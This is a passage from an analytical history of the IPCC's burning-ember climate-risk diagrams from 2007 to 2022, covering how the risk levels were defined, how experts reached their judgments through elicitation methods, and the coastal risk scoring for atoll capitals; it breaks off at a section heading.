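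Zommers and colleagues point out that the 2007 report's chapter on ecosystems still used ember-like colours to show risks along two paths of warming, and that another chapter graded the vulnerability of key sectors in a similar way. So the IPCC could publish such colours in its chapters, where governments do not approve the text line by line.

### Interests and national habits

Schneider blamed national interests. Mahony doesn't dismiss them but thinks they explain too little. He draws on what the political scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls civic epistemology, the customary ways in which a country decides what counts as reliable public knowledge. In his account, American officials and courts are used to settling disputes with numbers and want evidence of harm before they regulate, so they are suspicious of expert judgment expressed in shades of orange. German environmental policy gives more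 weight to early warnings.

He finds some support for this in the review of the 2001 draft. US government reviewers called the evidence on impacts "very speculative". A German government reviewer complained that the bars made the danger look too distant, since corals were already bleaching and glaciers already shrinking, and worried that black-and-white copies would make this worse.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Mahony could not tell who had written individual comments, and some may have come from outside experts whom a government had consulted. He concentrates on two countries, and American habits can't explain why Saudi Arabia or China would object. It is also unclear whether more numbers would have satisfied the Americans, because the draft already included a graph of probabilities and their reviewers still wanted every reference to dangerous interference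 removed. An economic interest in avoiding regulation and a cultural preference for hard proof would lead to much the same comments, so the documents give little basis for choosing between them.

### The update in a journal, and what review can check

The authors then took the diagram to scientific journals, trying *Nature* and *Science* first. According to the people Mahony interviewed, the criticism there concerned "the subjective nature" of the work, and reviewers asked for more traceability and firmer support for each decision. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it in 2009. Joel Smith was first author, as he had been in 2001, and most of the others, including Schneider and Mastrandrea, had worked on the 2007 chapter. They printed the old and new bars side by side, and the red begins at lower temperatures in the new ones.

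Smith and his co-authors acknowledged that the judgments were subjective. Zommers and colleagues quote them as arguing that the results were still robust because the judgments "were vetted by three rounds of IPCC review". They added that governments had approved them in the summaries of both the Working Group II report and the Synthesis Report.

The Working Group II report as a whole drew 37,078 review comments, and the authors had to answer every one. Reviewers can find missed studies, claims that go beyond their sources and sentences that contradict each other. They can also make the authors explain themselves, as the American comments did. A gross error in the written conclusions would probably have been caught.

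But the three review rounds and the approvals support only the chapter's written findings, not the exact shades that the authors drew from them. The text included conclusions about where each risk passed from one level to the next, and reviewers could challenge those. The new figure came too late for the draft that governments reviewed, which still carried the 2001 bars. Governments rejected the new figure when they saw it in Brussels, so only PNAS completed a review of the shades.

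Further rounds would not have solved a more basic problem, which is that outsiders, as in 2001, saw only the conclusion the group had agreed on. Reviewers who found a transition at 2 °C reasonable might have found 1.5 or 2.5 °C equally reasonable. If so, their lack of objection is only weak evidence for the number. A better test would be to have a second group work from the same evidence.

The 2007 team was almost entirely new, but it wasn't such a group, because it was updating the 2001 bars with newer research. Any agreement with the earlier bars could come from copying, and any difference could come from the new evidence. Formal elicitation, which IPCC authors began to use for the embers a decade later, deals with part of this problem by recording individual judgments before the group discusses them. Schneider and Mastrandrea had themselves asked in 2005 for a traceable account whenever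 an analyst defines danger, but in 2009 readers still couldn't trace a colour on the new bars to the judgments of the people who had placed it.

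## 2010–2017: defined risk levels and confidence ratings

In March 2014 governments approved a Working Group II Summary for Policymakers that included a burning-ember diagram, seven years after they had turned one down. Delegates approved the summary after meeting for five days, according to *Summary report, 25–29 March 2014* (2014) by IISD, the institute that publishes the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*. This time the diagram was also in a chapter of the report, so the procedural objection of 2007 no longer applied.

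Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues (2014) set out the criteria for each colour in the chapter *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities*. Three years later, O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2017) reviewed the diagram in *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks* and explained the evidence behind each transition. They concluded that newer research confirmed most of the judgments. This is weak support, because all of them had worked on the Fifth Assessment Report and were evaluating their own work. But their account is much fuller than any from the 2001 or 2007 teams.

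### What each colour requires

The definitions depend on a list of criteria for key risks, which the 2014 team adapted from the 2007 criteria for key vulnerabilities. A risk counts as key because of its magnitude, its probability and timing, its irreversibility or persistence, or the limited ability of societies to reduce it. Oppenheimer and colleagues then defined the four levels as follows:

- **White (undetectable):** scientists cannot detect any associated impacts and attribute them to climate change.
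- **Yellow (moderate):** scientists can both detect associated impacts and attribute them to climate change, with at least medium confidence. The authors also take the other key-risk criteria into account.
- **Red (high):** the risk is one of severe and widespread impacts, and the authors judge it to be high on one or more of the criteria.
- **Purple (very high):** all the criteria point to very high risk, including irreversibility or persistence and a limited ability to adapt.

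The test for yellow works well only for warming that has already happened, because nobody can detect a future impact. Researchers had detected lower wheat yields in Europe and South Asia and attributed them to climate change, so the bar for the distribution of impacts turns yellow at recent temperatures. Global aggregate impacts had not passed the test by 2014, so the authors had to use projections to place yellow on that bar. One study of 16,857 species found that about 2 °C of warming would put 24–50% of birds and 22–44% of amphibians at increased risk of extinction. Central estimates of the economic loss ranged from 0 to 3% of world GDP for warming of 1.9 to 3.0 °C.

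The test caused a different problem for an ember on sea-level rise in the Fifth Assessment's Synthesis Report. Population growth and coastal development had increased flood losses far more than climate change had, so the authors could not attribute the losses to warming. They used the attribution of sea-level rise itself instead, which means that "moderate" has a slightly different meaning on different bars.

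Red requires a risk to meet "one or more" of the criteria, while purple requires it to meet "all" of them. Purple therefore marks severe harms with few options for limiting them, which aren't always the largest harms. For example, losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by up to 7 metres and would be irreversible on a human timescale, yet the bar for large-scale singular events has no purple below about 5.6 °C, the top of the diagram. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the ice might take a millennium to melt, which could leave time to adapt or to bring temperatures back down. The bar for unique and threatened systems turns purple at around 2.6 °C because reefs and Arctic species have few such options.

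The table shows the temperatures at which the 2014 colours change, in °C above pre-industrial levels. It includes the 2017 paper's slight revision to singular events. "Recent" means the 1986–2005 average, about 0.6 °C above pre-industrial levels.

| Reason for concern | White to yellow | Yellow to red | Red to purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | below recent | 1.1–1.6 °C | around 2.6 °C |
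| Extreme weather events | recent | around 1.6 °C | none |
| Distribution of impacts | recent | 1.6–2.6 °C | around 4.6 °C |
| Global aggregate impacts | recent to 1.6 °C | around 3.6 °C | none |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.6–1.6 °C | 1.6–4.0 °C | none below 5.6 °C |

Many of the figures end in .6 because the authors worked in round numbers above recent temperatures and later converted them to a pre-industrial baseline, so the decimals suggest more precision than was intended. The change of baseline also seems to have confused Princeton University's press office. Its release on *The fire through the smoke* (2017) puts unique ecosystems at high risk at 1 °C above pre-industrial levels and singular events at around 3 °C, which look like the figures measured from 1986–2005.

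### From 102 key risks to five bars

The chapter 19 team used two sources of evidence to set the colours. It provisionally placed them on each bar using studies of impacts. Meanwhile, it asked the writers of the other chapters, which covered regions and sectors such as food, health and the oceans, for the key risks that worried them most. Zommers and colleagues give the number of key risks as 102.

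The chapter writers combined the criteria with their own judgment. For instance, they ranked the loss of rural livelihoods above that of urban ones because people were already leaving the countryside in large numbers and climate change would probably add to the pressure. They saw heat deaths as widespread and imminent, but considered the link between climate and insect-borne disease less direct and harder to quantify. This approach favours harms that researchers can measure, which may not be the ones that matter most. Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledged that other authors might have submitted a different list.

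The chapter 19 team condensed the 102 risks into eight groups and matched each group to one or more reasons for concern. It matched coastal flooding and sea-level rise to all five, and inland flooding in cities to extreme weather and the distribution of impacts. The team then used the eight groups to confirm or revise its preliminary placements, and settled each transition by consensus, as the 2001 team had done.

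For extreme heat, for example, the chapter writers described the hazard (more frequent and intense heat, worse in cities) and the people most vulnerable to it, including the old, the very young and those with chronic illnesses. They added that some local health and emergency services could not adapt to the new level of risk, citing the 2003 European heatwave. The chapter 19 team turned this into one of its eight groups, covering death and illness during extreme heat, especially among vulnerable city dwellers and people who work outdoors. The team matched the group to extreme weather, because heat does the damage directly, and to the distribution of impacts, because both heat and people's ability to cope with it vary from place to place.

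The extreme weather bar was yellow at recent temperatures partly because of the effects of heat. Researchers had detected changes in deaths from temperature extremes in some regions and attributed them to climate change. The other main evidence was coral bleaching during marine heatwaves.

Red was harder to place because few studies had projected what more heat would do to people. The authors instead used a projection of the heat itself. By about 2035, 25–30% of daily maximum temperatures would exceed a level that only 10% exceeded between 1961 and 1990. Average global warming over the period to 2035 would stay below about 1.6 °C, so the authors placed red there. In effect, they chose a date by which extremes would have changed a lot and then looked up the temperature. O'Neill and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective". Brian O'Neill, the lead author, said in *The fire through the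 smoke* that scientists have fewer studies of how many people might die from extreme heat than of how many heatwaves there might be.

Heat was also matched to the bar for the distribution of impacts, but had much less effect there. That bar's transitions rest mainly on crop yields and water supplies, since those were the subjects with enough research to link impacts to particular temperatures. The matching therefore determined which risks the authors considered for each bar, but how much each risk counted depended largely on the available research.

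The authors placed the change from yellow to red for unique and threatened systems partly by interpolation, roughly halfway between the bar's other two transitions. They also had supporting evidence, including a projection that the Arctic would lose more than 2 million square kilometres of sea ice, or 30%, at around 1.6 °C. Readers could not tell from the diagram that this placement was partly interpolated.

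### High and medium confidence

The Fifth Assessment and the 2017 paper also gave the transitions confidence ratings. For extreme weather, Oppenheimer and colleagues had high confidence that the risk was already moderate and medium confidence that it would be high after another 1 °C of warming.

The gap makes sense given the heat example. The authors could base the lower transition on deaths and bleaching that had already occurred. For the upper one, they had good projections of heat and heavy rain but little research on the consequences. Vulnerability could also rise or fall before the world got that warm. France had shown that a country can reduce its vulnerability to heat, and wider use of air conditioning could do the same elsewhere, but population growth, urbanisation and migration were exposing more people in Asia and Africa.

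Confidence can also rise with temperature. For global aggregate impacts, the authors had medium confidence in moderate risk at 1.6–2.6 °C but high confidence in high risk at around 3.6 °C, because they expected extensive biodiversity loss. The economic evidence is much weaker. O'Neill and colleagues found too few economic studies above 3 °C to support any judgment about damage. The bar combines biodiversity loss and economic damage, so a finance minister could easily take the "high confidence" as applying to economic losses.

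Even researchers who work on embers can report the ratings differently. Zommers and colleagues give high confidence for the first transition on the unique systems bar, while O'Neill and colleagues give medium. This is probably because the 2014 chapter expresses high confidence that some of these systems are already at risk, which is different from saying at what temperature the risk began. Scientists can be very sure that the Arctic is changing but much less sure whether the change became detectable at 0.3 or 0.5 °C.

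Working Group I judged that the threshold for eventually losing almost all of the Greenland ice sheet lies above about 1 °C (low confidence) and below about 4 °C (medium confidence). The embers show the risk from singular events becoming high over a narrower range, 1.6–4.0 °C. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the ranges differ because theirs "implicitly incorporates a quantification" of what those confidence levels imply. This means they treated the low-confidence end of the range as less probable, although the IPCC's confidence levels have no probabilities attached. The weighting was implicit, so readers can't check how large it was.

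### Consistency and likelihood

Zommers and colleagues quote the complaint that the IPCC's expert judgment was "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". For example, in comments archived by the IPCC, a reviewer of the draft chapter 19 had pointed to an apparent discrepancy between Working Groups I and II over Greenland and suggested that the author teams for five chapters work out a joint conclusion.

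One call for reform came from Michael Oppenheimer, who had been one of the three coordinating lead authors of chapter 19. In *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change*, Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke (2016) argued that judgment is unavoidable even in numerical climate models, and that scientists need formal methods to combine judgment with models consistently and reproducibly. As an example, they merged two analyses of Antarctic ice loss this century using probabilistic inversion, which works backwards from a stated spread of outcomes to a spread of model inputs that would produce it.

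A formal method of collecting expert judgment works for ice loss because ice loss is a physical quantity that experts can estimate in numbers and later compare with measurements. No measurement can show whether extreme weather became a "high" risk at 1.6 °C. A formal method could still make the embers more consistent by requiring every group to answer the same questions and record its answers, but it couldn't show that the answers were right.

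In 2018, climate scientist Rowan Sutton proposed that the IPCC's Working Group I convey likelihood together with severity, because its focus on the likely range of outcomes can draw attention away from less likely but much more damaging ones. In a hypothetical case, a 70% chance of losing 10 reefs gives an expected loss of 7, while a 5% chance of losing 200 gives an expected loss of 10. A summary limited to likely outcomes would omit the second risk, even though it is larger. Oppenheimer and colleagues noted that people often represent risk as probability multiplied by consequences, but their diagram shows neither factor separately.

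There is a reasonable case for leaving probabilities off the bars. Likelihood is already one of the criteria for the risk level, so a phrase such as "70% chance of high risk" would count it twice. The 70% would also be ambiguous, since the extreme weather bar covers heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfires and coastal floods, each with its own probability. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no single measure works for a whole reason for concern and that the scale is inherently qualitative and nonlinear. The step from yellow to red need not equal the step from red to purple, which is a problem for the numerical risk index researchers later built from the colours.

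The other argument is that harm at a given temperature also depends on how vulnerable society is, so anyone estimating the probability of that harm would first need probabilities for what kind of society will face it. In the studies that O'Neill and colleagues compared, with about 2.6 °C of warming and middling assumptions about society, the effect of climate change on hunger ranged from 12 million fewer people at risk to 151 million more. The total number of people at risk of hunger depended much more on how societies developed than on how much the climate changed. One study in the 2014 chapter found that higher dikes and replenished beaches in Europe, costing about €3 billion a year by 2100, could cut the number of people affected by coastal flooding each year from hundreds of thousands to a few thousand.

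The chapter 19 team sketched a version of the ember with a second axis for exposure and vulnerability, so that the colour depended on society as well as temperature. But the team judged there was too little research to fill in this version with confidence for any of the five reasons for concern.

These are good reasons not to print one percentage on a whole bar, but they apply much less well to a single physical event, such as passing the threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet. The chance of that at a given temperature doesn't depend on how many people live on the coast or how rich they are, and the authors had already done some implicit quantification to place the colours. Publishing those odds next to the ember, with the colour still showing the overall judgment, would partly provide what Sutton wanted.

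### The UN dialogue and the Paris Agreement

Between 2013 and 2015, governments held meetings with scientists under the UN climate convention to review whether a limit of 2 °C was an adequate long-term goal. O'Neill and colleagues report that the reasons for concern and three extra embers from the Synthesis Report informed these meetings, known as the structured expert dialogue.

The extra embers covered hazards that global temperature captures poorly. One covered the rate of warming, which the 2001 team had left out for lack of evidence. It was based on a comparison of how fast climate zones would move across the land and how fast species can follow. Moderate risk began where the zones moved faster than the slowest trees on flat ground, and very high risk began where they moved faster than the typical species in every group assessed. This is closer to a rule than anything behind the five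 main embers, because both speeds can be measured.

A second ember showed ocean acidification, with moderate risk at around 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, high risk from about 500 and very high risk beyond about 700. A third showed sea-level rise, with moderate risk at about 10 cm above the 1986–2005 level and high risk at about 100 cm.

The main diagram gave delegates choosing between 1.5 and 2 °C a fairly clear comparison. At 2 °C, the risks to unique systems and from extreme weather were high, and two other reasons for concern were between moderate and high. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C would lower the first two to between moderate and high. The dialogue's final report in 2015 treated 2 °C as an upper limit to defend, not as a safe level of warming. That December, the Paris Agreement set a goal of holding warming "well below 2 °C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to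 1.5 °C.

O'Neill and colleagues write that the embers contributed to this stronger goal. *The fire through the smoke* also credits the reasons for concern with a part in the policy discussions, and Zommers and colleagues say more cautiously that IPCC reports informed the goal. None of these sources is independent, because the first two come from the diagram's authors and a university that employed one of them, and the third comes from a team that included several IPCC authors.

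The 2014 embers also came too late to explain why governments were considering limits of 2 °C or 1.5 °C. Governments had already recognised the 2 °C limit in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, which called for a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5 °C. The embers may have helped to make the case that 2 °C was not safe, but delegates also had the rest of the Fifth Assessment, and small island states had been pressing for a lower limit for years. To show that the diagram changed anyone's position, a historian would need interviews or negotiating records like those Mahony used for the 2007 dispute.

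## 2018–2019: written protocols for expert judgment

The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming added embers for particular sectors and ecosystems to the existing ones for the five reasons for concern. It also listed the temperatures assigned to the transitions, so readers no longer had to measure them off the diagram. But readers still saw only the agreed result, not the individual judgments behind it.

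Two special reports in 2019 each dealt with part of this problem. For the report on climate change and land, a group of authors followed a written procedure for collecting individual judgments and turning them into a shared one. In the report on the oceans and frozen regions, the chapter on sea-level rise used a points system. Much of the detail comes from Zommers and colleagues, eight of whom developed the land procedure and three others of whom worked on the ocean embers. Readers can check their account against the long supplements to both reports.

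### Eight experts and three rounds

Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material*, describe the land procedure as a mixture of two established methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), they discuss their answers with a facilitator. Before asking for any temperatures, the team wrote down the research question, the rules for choosing experts, the material the experts would receive, and its plans for collecting and analysing the answers. This made it harder to change the rules later to suit the results.

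Eight land report authors from different chapters, regions and disciplines took part. The team summarised evidence from more than 300 journal articles in a shared database. Each entry had columns for what the study measured, the region, the scope for adaptation, and the impact at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 °C of warming. Many of the temperature columns are empty because most studies linked their results to at most two levels of warming.

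The experts then agreed on numerical ranges for each risk level. For example, a risk counted as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or to affect 50 to 300 million hectares (50 million hectares is about the area of Spain). The 2014 definitions had no such figures, so two experts could interpret "severe and widespread" differently.

The criteria seem to have guided the experts' judgments without fully determining them. The land report has separate embers for two possible futures, one with slow population growth and less inequality, and one with fast population growth and weak development. The risk to food security is halfway from yellow to red at 3.0 °C in the first future and at 1.5 °C in the second. In the database, Byers and colleagues estimate that 118 million exposed and vulnerable people would face changes in crop yields in the first future at 3 °C, and 20 million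 in the second at 1.5 °C. The same colour goes with numbers that differ almost sixfold, so the experts can't have based the colours on the number of people affected alone. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because they also had evidence on food prices and hunger.

In the first round, each expert worked alone and gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the temperature of every transition, with reasons. The team removed the names, combined and plotted the answers, and sent the results back to everyone. In the second round, the experts could revise their figures, and they typically went back to the literature on transitions where their answers had differed from the others'.

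The last round was a group discussion. One expert presented an ember, explained the choice of transitions and cited the supporting studies, and the group then discussed each transition until it reached consensus. Anonymity had protected junior or hesitant members in the earlier rounds. In this round, the facilitator had to protect them by making sure the group properly considered every view backed by evidence.

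### The ember for food stability

Food stability is how steady food supplies and prices are from year to year. Zommers and colleagues use this ember to show how the experts' opinions changed. They turned the experts' answers for each transition into a probability curve and compared the curves from the first two rounds. Hurlbert and colleagues report the final ranges, which the group settled in discussion.

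| Transition | Spread of answers from round 1 to round 2 | Final range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to yellow | narrowed | 0.75–0.85 °C | high |
| Yellow to red | little change | 0.9–1.4 °C | medium |
| Red to purple | narrowed | 1.5–2.5 °C | medium |

In the second round, the experts moved closer together on when the risk becomes detectable and when it becomes very high. They did not move much closer on when it becomes high, even after seeing each other's figures and reasons. Yet the final range for the transition to high risk is half as wide as the one for very high risk, so the width of a final range is a poor guide to how much the experts disagreed during the process.

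The experts' temperatures for very high risk moved closer together partly because they agreed on what adaptation includes and where its limits lie. They had started with different ideas about both, and a risk counts as very high only if people have little ability left to adapt. The agreement made the embers more consistent, but the group learned nothing new about harvests from it.

The range for the first transition is only a tenth of a degree wide, and the evidence for it looks thinner than its high confidence suggests. About a third of the database entries on stability concern the food price spikes between 2007 and 2011. Some connect the weather to prices, including one on a Chinese drought that contributed to a doubling of world wheat prices and affected the price of bread in Egypt. Others blame much of the increase on export bans by countries such as India and Vietnam, or on investors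 in agricultural futures. Yellow requires that impacts be attributed to climate change, which is hard to do for these spikes.

For the transition to purple, few of the entries link an impact on stability to warming of 2 °C or more, so the experts had to extrapolate from past price shocks to a warmer world. They may well have been right that the risk grows quickly, but for this transition the procedure recorded their judgment of studies that mostly didn't address the question.

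### Narrow ranges and high confidence

With the same evidence, an expert could be fairly confident that a risk becomes high between 1 and 3 °C, or much less confident that it does so between 1.8 and 2.0 °C. The narrow range, if it is right, would be more useful to a policymaker choosing between 1.5 and 2 °C. According to Zommers and colleagues, the land experts looked for a compromise in their discussions between the narrowest possible range and the highest possible confidence rating.

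In the land report, transitions with wider temperature ranges tend to have lower confidence. Hurlbert and colleagues list 30 transitions for ten embers. The average width is about 0.4 °C for transitions with high confidence, 0.8 °C for medium and 1.1 °C for low.

This is because the amount of evidence varies. Many studies of permafrost agree, so experts can give a narrow range and still be confident. Studies of soil erosion are scarce, so experts have low confidence even in a range of 4 to 6 °C for the change to very high risk. The trade-off between a narrow range and high confidence applies when experts choose a range for one transition from the available evidence.

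The width of a transition does not always match its confidence rating. The risk to the nutritional value of food becomes high between 1.9 and 2.2 °C, but confidence in this narrow range is low. The risk from coastal flooding and erosion becomes very high between 1.8 and 2.7 °C, a range three times as wide, with high confidence. A reader who judged certainty from the blur alone would wrongly trust the nutrition estimate more, so the diagram also needs to show the confidence ratings.

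Even with both pieces of information, readers can't tell how much wider the nutrition range would have to be to get a high rating, because the confidence levels have no probabilities attached. If the experts had agreed to give ranges they were 90% sure of, the width alone would show how uncertain they were. Such ranges would make sense only once everyone agreed on what "high" means, and the numerical criteria were a step towards that agreement.

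### Points for four kinds of coast

Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues (2019), in *Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low-Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities*, judged the risk at the end of this century to four kinds of coast: rich cities, the urban islands of atoll nations, large tropical farming deltas and Arctic communities. Michael Oppenheimer, who helped to lead the chapter, had earlier called for formal methods, but the team did not use a formal elicitation. They did explain how they reached their judgments much more clearly than earlier reports had.

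The authors scored each coast on nine metrics:

- **Exposure and vulnerability:** the density of people, buildings and infrastructure, and the damage to natural buffers such as reefs and mangroves.
- **Hazards:** flooding, erosion (or thawing permafrost) and salt getting into fresh water and soil.
- **Responses:** engineered defences, restoring ecosystems, moving people and buildings, and limiting subsidence.

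Each metric received a score for the present day, with up to 6 points for one that adds to risk and negative points for responses that reduce it. The score was then adjusted for three amounts of global sea-level rise by 2100, relative to 1986–2005: 43 cm, the average projection with low emissions; 84 cm, the average with high emissions; and 110 cm, the upper end of the likely range with high emissions. At each step, the score could rise or fall by up to 3 points.

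For every amount of sea-level rise, the scoring covered two levels of response: one in which communities do little more than they do today, and one in which they do everything technically possible, with minimal financial, social or political barriers. The unweighted sum of the nine scores ranges from 0 to 75. It would reach 75 if five harmful metrics each scored 6 today (30 points) and gained 3 points at each of the three steps (another 45).

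A total of zero is white, and eight nearly equal bands of about nine points each cover the rest of the scale. Yellow runs from 10 to 18, red from 29 to 37 and purple from 47 to 56, with transitions in between. A purple-black colour, added above purple, marks "extremely high" risk.

### The atoll capitals

The scores for urban atoll islands are based on Malé in the Maldives, South Tarawa in Kiribati and Funafuti in Tuvalu. For the present day, Oppenheimer and colleagues give the islands 5 points for the density of people and buildings. Malé has about 65,700 people per square kilometre, and many homes in South Tarawa stand less than 1.8 metres above sea level. Damaged reefs and mangroves add 5 points, flooding 5, erosion 4 and salt 2, for a total of 21. Existing defences take off 2 points and replanted mangroves 1, leaving 18.

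With 43 cm of sea-level rise and little extra adaptation, flooding adds 3 points and the other four harmful metrics add 2 each, raising the total to 29. Maximum adaptation would take off 7 points: 2 for better defences, 2 for restored ecosystems and 3 for moving people away from the shore. The same method gives the other totals in the table. The table uses the authors' labels.

| Sea-level rise by 2100 | Little extra adaptation | Maximum adaptation |
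|---|---|---|
| Present day | 18, moderate | – |
| 43 cm | 29, moderate to high | 22, moderate to high |
| 84 cm | 41, high to very high | 34, high |
| 110 cm | 53, very high | 43, high to very high |

The great advantage of this approach is that a reader can disagree with a particular number. For example, at 110 cm maximum adaptation lowers the total by 10 points, and moving people accounts for 9 of them. An atoll has little land to spare, so those 9 points depend on the assumption that residents could move to other islands in the same atoll or to artificially raised ones. A reader who thinks that unrealistic can add the 9 points back, which raises the total to 52, a very high score.

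Readers can also find small mistakes, which nobody outside the author team could have done in 2001 or 2007. Three of the 28 total scores seem to be labelled one band too low, including the score of 29 for 43 cm, which should count as high by the published cut-offs. The explanation for ecosystem restoration at 84 cm implies a score of −2, but the results table lists 0, though this doesn't affect the colour.

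A more serious problem is how totals become colours. Zommers and colleagues describe the present flood risk in all three places as high to very high. On their scale for individual metrics, density, damaged ecosystems and flooding are each one point short of very high. Yet the total of 18 makes the islands yellow, because the 75-point scale leaves room for future sea-level rise. Even a place with the maximum of 30 points today would only be red. Red and purple are placed by dividing a range into equal parts, without checking whether 29 points corresponds to "severe and widespread" harm. Zommers and colleagues accept that researchers still need to validate the link between the scores and risk.

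Adding the scores without weights is also a choice, and it makes salt in the groundwater count as much per point as flooding, although Malé relies on desalinated seawater. The study assumes that density stays roughly stable, but raises the density score by 8 points between today and a sea-level rise of 110 cm because the same crowded shore is in more danger when the sea is higher. The flooding score already rises for much the same reason, so some of the harm may be counted twice.

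The sea-level figures also leave out changes in storms and waves. When the IPCC reused these embers in the Sixth Assessment's synthesis, it warned that stronger cyclones could raise the risks. The projections also omit the sinking of land caused by pumping out water, oil and gas. This omission matters a lot in the deltas, where the embers nevertheless include the benefit of limiting subsidence.

Comparisons between the four coasts are probably more reliable than the colours themselves, because the same rules apply to each coast. In the worst case for sea level, a rise of 110 cm, rich cities score 27 with little extra adaptation and 12 with maximum adaptation. The score of 12 is lower than the atoll capitals' score today.

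However, different people scored different coasts. The supplement names two main authors for each, such as Virginie Duvat and Alexandre Magnan for the atolls, and Maya Buchanan and Oppenheimer for the cities. Specialists were a sensible choice, but the justification for the atoll scores relies repeatedly on Duvat's own research. Without separate scores from other experts, readers can't tell whether a stricter pair would have given the atolls 18 or 25.

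### Delphi, SHELF and Cooke's classical model

Other fields, especially medicine, have long used formal methods to collect expert judgments where data are lacking. Zommers and colleagues compare several of these methods and report that reviews have found no single one best for every purpose. The table compares three of them with the land procedure.

| | Delphi | SHELF | Classical model | Land report |
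|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts first answer privately | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Several rounds of private answers | yes | no | no | yes |
| Experts discuss their answers directly | no | yes | no | yes |
| Test questions determine each expert's weight | no | no | yes | no |

The Delphi method mainly guards against people deferring to a dominant colleague. Experts see each other's answers without names, and the organisers combine the answers statistically instead of having the group negotiate a shared one. But experts can't question each other, so two people may disagree for several rounds without noticing that they mean different things by "adaptation".

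SHELF deals with that kind of misunderstanding. Typically, six to ten experts receive training in giving probabilities, then submit their answers privately. A trained facilitator then leads a discussion of the combined result until the group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would conclude. A persuasive speaker can still sway the group, so the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator.

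Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten quantities and say they are 90% sure of each range. If nine of the true values fall within the first expert's ranges but only four within the second's, the second is badly overconfident and gets less weight. Experts also get more weight for narrower ranges, so they can't do well just by giving enormous ones. If the two experts then estimate an unknown temperature at 1.5 and 2.5 °C, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average is 1.7 °C, compared with 2.0 °C under equal weights.

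Neither IPCC report tested its experts with questions whose answers were known. The colours themselves can't be checked this way, but organisers could ask about related facts, such as how far wheat yields fell in a particular heatwave or how much of an island a past storm flooded. Such questions could expose overconfidence about impacts, though they couldn't settle which losses count as severe.

The land report had a facilitator, but Zommers and colleagues recommend a moderator who is neither a chapter author nor a participant, which suggests that the facilitator was one or the other. A facilitator who had helped write the chapter might find it hard to give an awkward objection enough time, especially near a deadline. The sea-level chapter had no independent rounds of scoring.

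Both reports could also have used a wider panel. The land panel's eight members were a normal number for SHELF, but all of them were writing the same report, which was the bigger problem. Zommers and colleagues argue that more varied groups may perform better, citing a 1993 study of strategic planning by top management teams. Strategic planning is quite different from judging climate risks, but people who have spent two years on the same drafts could plausibly share the same blind spots.

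### Agreement and accuracy

The experts' answers on food stability may have moved closer together because the experts had learned something, or simply because they had moved towards the middle. Suppose a group's estimates range from 1.0 to 2.2 °C with an average of 1.6 °C, and the right answer is 2.0 °C. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the range shrinks to 1.3–1.9 °C. The experts agree more, but their average is still 0.4 °C too low and the right answer is now outside their range.

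Convergence improves accuracy if the experts who are wrong move further than those who are right. The land procedure gave this some chance because experts shared their reasons as well as their numbers. An expert who had missed an important study could find out about it and correct the estimate. But experts typically reread the literature where their answer differed from the others', so an expert in the majority had less reason to check than one in the minority, even if the majority was wrong.

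Zommers and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Singh and colleagues asked experts about risks to ecosystems in New Zealand bays. Working in groups made the experts more consistent but also more uncertain. If discussion can increase both agreement and uncertainty, a narrower spread of answers does not by itself show that experts know more. The finding also suggests that a good discussion should sometimes end with a wider range, which is hard to achieve when the group is trying to keep transitions narrow.

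A mistake in the shared database can also mislead all eight experts in the same direction. One entry takes a finding that maize and soybean yields fall by 6% for each day above 30 °C and lists the loss as 12% per day at 2 °C of global warming and 18% per day at 3 °C, which seems to confuse hot days with degrees of global warming. One bad entry among hundreds probably changed little, but anonymous rounds can't correct an error that all the experts have accepted.

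The database also contained some of the IPCC's earlier colour ratings. The entries on nutrition include the 2018 report, with a note that the risk was already yellow at 0.87 °C. An expert who relied on that entry would treat a previous panel's judgment as evidence, much as the 2007 team did when it started from the 2001 bars.

The land procedure allows another eight experts to check a result by going through the same rounds with the same database, criteria and questions. If they also put red for food stability at about 0.9–1.4 °C, readers would know that the result doesn't depend on which experts took part. It could still be wrong if the studies themselves were misleading.

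### A common protocol

Zommers and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Experts would score each cause of a risk separately, as in the sea-level chapter, and would work independently over several rounds before a group discussion, as in the land report. They think this would be especially useful for risks to human wellbeing or security, where few studies link the harm to a particular temperature. For the atolls, eight people would each score flooding, erosion and the other metrics, and readers could see which scores the experts disagreed about.

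They also want the IPCC to adopt a standard protocol that specifies what information experts receive, how they give their individual answers and how the group reaches a consensus. Teams would publish it in advance, along with their evidence tables and scores. The criteria for each risk level would stay the same across chapters and reports. A standard computer program would turn the numbers into colours, so that differences in drawing couldn't make a bar redder from one report to the next.

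All of this takes time, and IPCC authors have little of it. They work in different time zones, have few meetings and limited funds, and must keep their drafts confidential, which makes it harder to bring in outsiders. A standard protocol would also make new embers harder to compare with older ones, because a change in a bar could come from the new method instead of new evidence. Zommers and colleagues want results to remain comparable with earlier reports, but nobody can rerun the earlier teams' poorly documented judgments. The 2022 assessment still had to update those bars, using a protocol of its own.

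## 2021–2023: the Sixth Assessment Report

IPCC authors first used a written elicitation procedure for the five reasons for concern in the Sixth Assessment Report. The results appeared in 2022 in chapter 16 of the Working Group II report. O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues describe the procedure in six pages of *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*. They started from the land report's protocol and made several changes, some of which did not improve it.

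### Five panels

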